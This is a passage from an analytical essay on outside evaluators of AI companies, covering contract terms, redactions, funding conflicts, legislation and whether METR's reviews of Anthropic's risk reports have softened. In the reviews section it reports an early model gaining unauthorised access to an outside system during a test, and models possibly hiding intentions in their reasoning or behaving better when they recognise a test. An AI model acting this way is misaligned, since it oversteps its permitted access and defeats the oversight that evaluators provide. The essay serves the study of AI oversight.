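| What is closed off? | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | For SecureBio, most things outside its chapter; Anthropic and Accenture were still settling the details in September | Internal Slack messages, and anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Slack messages, and material outside each agreed scope |
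| Who may be interviewed? | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague | Unclear | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | For Transluce, researchers whom OpenAI has approved; unclear for METR and Goodfire |
| Who controls publication? | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic must approve SecureBio's report; unsettled for Accenture in September | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions | The evaluators, after OpenAI's redactions; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
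| How are redactions disclosed? | METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Unclear | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | OpenAI says evaluators can disclose major redactions |
| Who can end it? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI; the planned length is four months | OpenAI; Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks |

The last row lists the company in every case because both companies let evaluators in voluntarily and no law requires them to continue. A contract could limit the company's power to end access by listing the permitted grounds, which is the strong form of the clause in Hale's terms.

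Publication terms have improved the most. In October 2025 METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole summary of the gpt-oss review, and in August 2026 it could not independently disclose redactions. Three months later, OpenAI agreed that it could not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and that Apollo could tell readers how the redactions affected its conclusions. That comes close to Hale's report, which has a sentence at the front telling readers how the redactions affect it. But OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to take it on trust.

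Terms also differ widely between evaluators at the same company. METR can publish a harsh conclusion about Anthropic that SecureBio, working from the same risk report, would need permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know the terms behind each evaluator's report. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

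### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics argue that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. WXPR quotes Von Arx as saying that no outside evaluator has access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni recalled hearing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He wrote that he asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

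The work is also narrow in scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest with reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that outsiders running such experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. According to thezvi, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

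OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving these assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. OpenAI says assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

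The critics are right about the promise. An employee who hears something odd at lunch can ask a colleague about it, search old messages and look into another team's work, but OpenAI's assessors can't do that without its help. Their access may still be enough for the questions they have agreed to answer. Narrow access was enough for David Anderson's review of closed court hearings, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run and keep changing its tests as it learns. The terms are much less suited to finding a problem that OpenAI hasn't mentioned, because the assessors can look only where OpenAI has agreed to let them.

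Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentioned that part of the monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in June, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records. Without access to those records, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark or a mistake, and the right to report a refusal discourages the company from refusing. But the engineer takes a risk by speaking. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on the approved list, so managers will know who wanted to talk.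 After the dismissals, some employees may decide not to approach an assessor. Private interviews like those METR proposed would reduce that risk, and Apollo could still be required to check each claim before publishing it.

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI may not be an audit. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to fix problems, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In the terms used for older bodies, that makes Goodfire mostly an adviser. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it is still awkward to criticise a company that might make such an offer again.

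### The same questions for Anthropic

METR's access at Anthropic is much closer to an employee's. Its team can see the systems that the company's own risk assessors see, and can publish without approval. The biggest gap in its access is model architecture, the design of the models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak these details. It says it generally tries to share them when they really matter, after internal approval.

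Anthropic's terms for newer evaluators are harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay. He wanted evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control, but the company reserves the right to comment on and approve newer evaluators' reports. It says these evaluators first need to learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship, and it wants to see that they can keep secrets. Secrecy is a fair concern with an organisation that has never handled such material, but Anthropic could address it by approving only redactions, as it does with METR, instead of whole reports.

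The tiers also give evaluators the hope of moving up. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after its current review. SecureBio therefore has to make any criticisms just before the company decides whether to promote it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends this as pressure, and it may well promote evaluators who are tough and competent. To remove the doubt, it could publish the conditions for promotion in advance, limit them to security and skill, and let someone else decide whether an evaluator has met them.

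OpenAI has created a similar incentive. It and Transluce hope to follow the six-week assessment with a longer one in early 2027, with more access and information on how test results affect decisions to release models. METR's next assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system depends on agreement about its scope. These evaluators will write their first reports knowing that they may be invited back on better terms, so a short assessment doesn't give them the freedom of an adviser in their final year.

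Accenture has more ordinary interests at stake. Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work, and Accenture already has a separate business promoting Anthropic's AI tools to large firms. Jefferson Public Radio found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. That other business, if it is significant, would probably disqualify Accenture under the standard in the researchers' letter, which appeared on the day of the announcement. Accenture could lose the sales work as well as the evaluation if it wrote a harsh report. But it is a very large firm with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic far more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main source of research material.

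METR takes no payment from AI companies, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR itself has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' employees, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. It also acknowledges that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It has written that this access, and its work with unreleased models, give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

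Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen evaluation organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told Jefferson Public Radio that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met those they assess. Like the declarations suggested for Hale's panel, METR's disclosures give facts that others can check, which makes them more useful than most. The disclosures don't make the ties harmless, but another organisation could use them to decide which of METR's conclusions to check.

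### Proposals for standards and money

Evaluators have little power to improve these terms by themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A common standard would help, because an evaluator could refuse a bad contract without seeming difficult, and readers could see which conditions a company had rejected. AEF-1 already does some of this, since its figure of 20 business days shows how short SecureBio's four were.

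In a January 2026 paper on auditing AI companies, Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest level involves a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest involves continuous checking that would be reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

OpenAI's pilots, which last weeks or months, resemble the lower levels of that scale. METR's team at Anthropic could become a continuous presence, but that alone would not reach the top level, because an auditor who reads logs on the company's computers still has to trust that the company has not altered or omitted any. The Hugging Face investigators noticed that their first transcripts were incomplete, but a careful deception would leave less obvious gaps. If companies published the level of each audit, readers would be less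 likely to mistake a cooperative six-week review for a thorough inspection.

The scale would not determine who pays. Together, Anthropic and Accenture have committed at least $400 million a year on average. CNBC reports that METR, one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026 and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donations can keep a few organisations independent, but they are unlikely to fund continuous work inside every large AI company.

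Anthropic says the money for evaluators should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". In a pooled fund, several companies would pay into one account, and its managers would hire the evaluators. This would address Koivula and Tlaie's worry about evaluators depending on one company's contracts. The Gujarat pollution trial is the best evidence that such a fund can work, though the fund was only one part of that reform.

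Who controls the contributions matters as much as who hires the evaluators. Suppose six companies pay $200 million a year into a voluntary fund, and the largest contributor provides $80 million of it. If that company leaves after a harsh report, every evaluator could face a 40% cut, including those who have never assessed it. Evaluators would therefore have a reason to discourage one another from criticising the company, much as Nixon's science advisers had. Compulsory contributions would solve that problem, but a company could still give less access to an evaluator it disliked.

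In 2025, Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed another system, in which the government would license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would give evaluators a reason not to be too lenient, provided the government checked their work and revoked licences. But Fathom describes its system as a marketplace, and if companies can choose among the licensed organisations, they can still look for a lenient one.

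### What the law requires

Just after the White House accord, Jefferson Public Radio reported that no law required AI companies to undergo outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

California has moved towards Fathom's system. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent verification organisations. One sets up what CNBC quotes as a "first-in-the-nation framework", and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. A register should make it easier to find a qualified auditor and harder for an unqualified one to pose as independent, but it does not oblige a company to give any auditor access. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using such organisations.

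The Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. Independent verification organisations are a central part of the bill, and Fathom helped draft some of its language. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told one of the bill's sponsors that the company supported the part on verification organisations. He has also written that OpenAI would rather have a federal requirement for independent technical assessments than separate state rules.

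A law requiring AI companies to have an outside evaluator might not protect any particular evaluator. If the law let each company choose its own, the company could replace a strict evaluator with a milder one after a bad report, as factories in Gujarat could under the old system. To prevent that, a regulator would have to assign the evaluators, or at least approve any decision to drop one.

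## Whether AI evaluators' judgements have softened

Evaluators who rely on a company for access have a reason to go easy on it. METR has published the longest series of reviews, so its record is the best place to check whether they do. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with AI companies affected how it wrote one report in 2026. However, its reviews of Anthropic became more critical between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews can't show whether METR's standards changed, because the models it reviewed also changed.

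### What METR admitted in May 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the public version. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits after reading their comments.

Other terms favoured the companies. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

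METR said its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. This reliance influenced the design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR wrote that it still stands by its claims and conclusions.

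A careful writer would drop a weak and minor claim about anybody, but dropping only the unflattering ones can bias a report. Suppose METR had ten doubtful claims that flattered a company and ten that embarrassed it. If it cut only the embarrassing ones, the report would be too favourable, even though METR could defend each cut. METR did not say whether it was equally strict with flattering claims. The silent exit leaves a similar gap, because readers know which four companies stayed but could not know if a fifth had left.

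METR's account is closer to Thomson's effectiveness trap than to value drift, since METR knew what it was leaving out. One reader commented underneath, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Thomson described the trap after he had left the government, but METR published its admission while it still had access to lose, which is a good sign of its honesty. Readers still can't correct the report, because they can't tell what is missing.

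### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed them since 2025. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was about whether a model might act on its own and contribute to a later disaster. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too sure that the model could not hide bad intentions when it wrote out its reasoning.

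METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Training that rewards or punishes what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to conceal things there. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the amount may not have been negligible. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed only one such interview before publication.

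METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low. It found several of the supporting claims weak, partly because the model might behave better when it recognises a test. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

That reassurance depends on people noticing incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of the same model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Because the incident happened in a test, it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for months.

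The harshest review came in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

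METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field, suggested that the model was not capable enough. METR told readers that the original argument had failed, which an evaluator that regularly served Anthropic's interests would be unlikely to do, even if a sceptic could say that METR found new grounds for the same conclusion.

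Two more reviews followed in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR had questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR then agreed, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

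| Review | Verdict on catastrophic risk | Main criticisms | What METR saw | Control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage | Low | Three significant issues and nine minor ones | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and staff interviews | Anthropic reviewed it and changed nothing |
| March 2026: sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Several weak supporting claims; tests might miss misbehaviour | Unredacted report and other non-public material | Unclear |
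| May 2026: automated research | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate | A weak survey and gaps in the argument | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | Unclear |
| October 2026: misalignment | Low | Methodology | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it and did neither; METR made minor wording changes |
| November 2026: automated research | Low | The models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say so |

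METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict all five times, but this is weak evidence of capture. Suppose Anthropic's verdicts are right 90% of the time and an honest evaluator would catch every mistake. An honest evaluator would then have a 59% chance of agreeing all five times, compared with 100% for a captured one. A reader who had put the chance of capture at 10% should raise it only to about 16%, then lower it again in light of the May review.

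The criticisms became more serious over the year, from overconfidence in some supporting claims to an inadequate argument and a threshold that the models may have crossed. If nothing else had changed, a softening evaluator's criticisms would have become milder. But Anthropic's models became more capable, so there was more to criticise. Similarly, if Ruth Hale's fuel depot became more dangerous every year, her reports could get harsher even while she was learning to tolerate more.

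### What readers could not check

Alongside the November review, METR published a broader study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

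METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. For example, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

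Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a second outside reviewer could still be given them in confidence to check METR's reading.

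Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She noted that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant's opinion is useful to people who never see the books because accountants largely agree on how to read them. AI evaluators have no such agreement yet, so an honest and well-informed team could still be wrong, and readers would have no way to find out.

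METR's staff had expected less acceleration than they found, according to thezvi. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of only 15% to 30% for the year. They became more worried after seeing Anthropic's data, so they seem to have learned from their access. But they also moved towards what Anthropic had been saying about itself, and a company about to sell shares to the public may not mind an alarming finding that its technology is improving quickly. METR's comment about the warning threshold is better evidence of independence, since Anthropic had less to gain from it.

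### Money, friends and being invited back

METR has strong rules about money. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. It does accept a large amount of free model use from AI companies, which it needs for its research.

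David Sacks and others criticise METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to The Straits Times, METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That is a good answer to a charge of being paid, but it doesn't address friendships, and METR's published ban on donations mentions employees but not investors. The ties give METR a motive to be lenient, but to show that they softened its judgement, Sacks would need to connect them to something METR wrote or left out.

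Other evaluators take a different approach to payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated. METR, which is funded by donations, has less to lose by offending a company than a paid evaluator, which could lose its fee as well as its access. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Donations spare METR the financial dependence, but an organisation that studies unreleased models can hardly avoid some operational dependence on the companies that own them.

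Greenblatt faced this problem himself before he joined METR, when he worked as a contractor at Anthropic to get the kind of model access that employees have. He accepted that a conflict remains even when a company grants access to outsiders, because researchers who want access may criticise the companies less. Someone else argued that most of the conflict remains in that case, but Greenblatt disagreed because an outsider is not an employee and owns no shares in the company. METR's admission in May partly supports both views. METR made allowances for the relationship even though it received no company pay, but it also felt free to say so publicly.

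Anthropic can decide each time whether to invite METR back. Its safety policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside reviews of its risk reports, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, can also request an outside review, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so for the August report. If the trust chose the reviewers, they would have less reason to worry about annoying Anthropic's managers.

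METR has so far suffered no visible penalty for its criticism. Three months after the harsh review of May 2026, it began studying Anthropic's internal data, and in October its staff moved into the company's offices. But a single case is weak evidence about the risk. Even if a harsh review had a 30% chance of ending an evaluator's access, METR would have had a 70% chance of keeping it. Anthropic would also attract more attention by dropping METR than by dropping a lesser-known evaluator.

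### Whether honest evaluators can still serve the companies

Some critics think METR's honesty is irrelevant. An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues this in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, which also covers Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The writer's first point is that an evaluation can prevent harm only if somebody must act on it. The writer knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model, and thought evaluators drew money and talent away from campaigning for laws that would force companies to act.

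The second concerns the burden of proof. If experts warn that a technology could kill everyone, its developers should have to show that it won't. Outside testing reverses that burden, because the company carries on until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

The third is that companies decide who gets access, when, and under what secrecy terms, while evaluators and company staff share friends and career paths. People at evaluation organisations told the writer that they could not publicly oppose the companies without losing access. The public may then take an evaluator's silence as a sign that there is no emergency. METR's chief executive had said she would not describe its early work as meaningful oversight, partly because METR's secrecy agreements gave it no formal permission to warn anyone.

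One commenter added that evaluators could make people complacent even without being timid. If an evaluator truthfully says that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, a listener who doesn't follow AI may relax and later regret it. METR's five verdicts of low risk could have this effect even if all were correct.

The best reply is that evaluation and regulation depend on each other. Several commenters pointed out that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. If evaluators are already doing this work, a law can require companies to give them access. This reply holds only if evaluators support such laws, or at least don't help companies argue that voluntary reviews are enough.

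Evaluation can also do some good without a law. METR's questions in 2025 led Anthropic to correct what it believed about its own training. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed the January 2026 incident. Anthropic found it later because it was assembling records to share with METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. These benefits came from having to answer an outsider's questions, so they would have followed even if METR's published verdicts had been too mild.

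But they don't answer the point about the burden of proof. METR found the risk low in all five of its reviews, so none of them gave Anthropic a reason to stop. The critics' argument will get a proper test when an evaluator reports a high risk and the company has to decide what to do.

### Looking for the warning signs

The five signs of trouble in an adviser's records can be compared with what METR has published.

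Outsiders can't check whether METR's public report was milder than the private ones it wrote for each of the four companies in 2026. In November, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's official review called it only plausible that the July models had crossed a warning threshold. The official wording may be softer, but Cotra was writing about November, and one person can be bolder than an organisation. Outsiders also can't learn much from informal remarks by METR's staff, because its confidentiality policy lets them comment on companies only from public information.

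METR admitted in May that it set a high bar for contesting redactions. By November it was describing every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, which is much better for readers. However, it did not say how many redactions it had tried to reverse.

Criticism can disappear from a review or arrive late. An earlier draft of the October 2025 review contained 17 minor issues and six significant ones, about twice as many as the final version. METR says that Anthropic had fixed many of them in its own report, but readers can't check this. In March and May 2026, METR let readers check the changes by publishing its original review beside an updated one, explaining the differences, and advising people to read the original. The main criticism from May is still in the updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

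According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, the milder March review appeared 29 days after the date of the document it covered. The harsher May review appeared at least 69 days after the February report it covered. Two reviews are too few to show a pattern, and a harsh finding may need more checking.

METR's recommendations have shrunk. In 2025 it made broad proposals, such as filtering the text that models learn from to remove discussions of how an AI might deceive people. Its proposals in May were mostly about improving a survey and reporting more evidence, but the review that contained them covered a narrower subject.

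METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. An evaluator who comes from an AI company may know where to look for problems. It would be more worrying if evaluators left to join the companies they assess, because hoping for such a job could make them lenient beforehand.

None of this is good evidence that METR's judgement has softened, and the May 2026 review is fairly good evidence against simple capture. The record does show that METR sometimes limits what it says to keep working with the companies. Finding out more would take data that outsiders don't have.

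| Question | Data that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Was METR stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones? | A log of every claim it dropped, with the reason |
| Did it accept redactions too easily? | Every request, METR's response and the result, for a cleared outsider to sample |
| Does criticism cost evaluators their access? | Every invitation, refusal and silent exit, across all evaluators and companies |
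| Did the hope of a job matter? | The dates of job discussions, set beside each person's reviews |
| Have METR's standards moved? | Ratings of the same fixed cases before and after access, and by similar people without it |

The last of these is the most urgent, because nobody can collect a first rating later. Six METR employees have been working inside Anthropic since October 2026. If they did not record their views beforehand, the best substitutes are their earlier publications, such as Greenblatt's forecast, and first ratings from whoever joins the team next.
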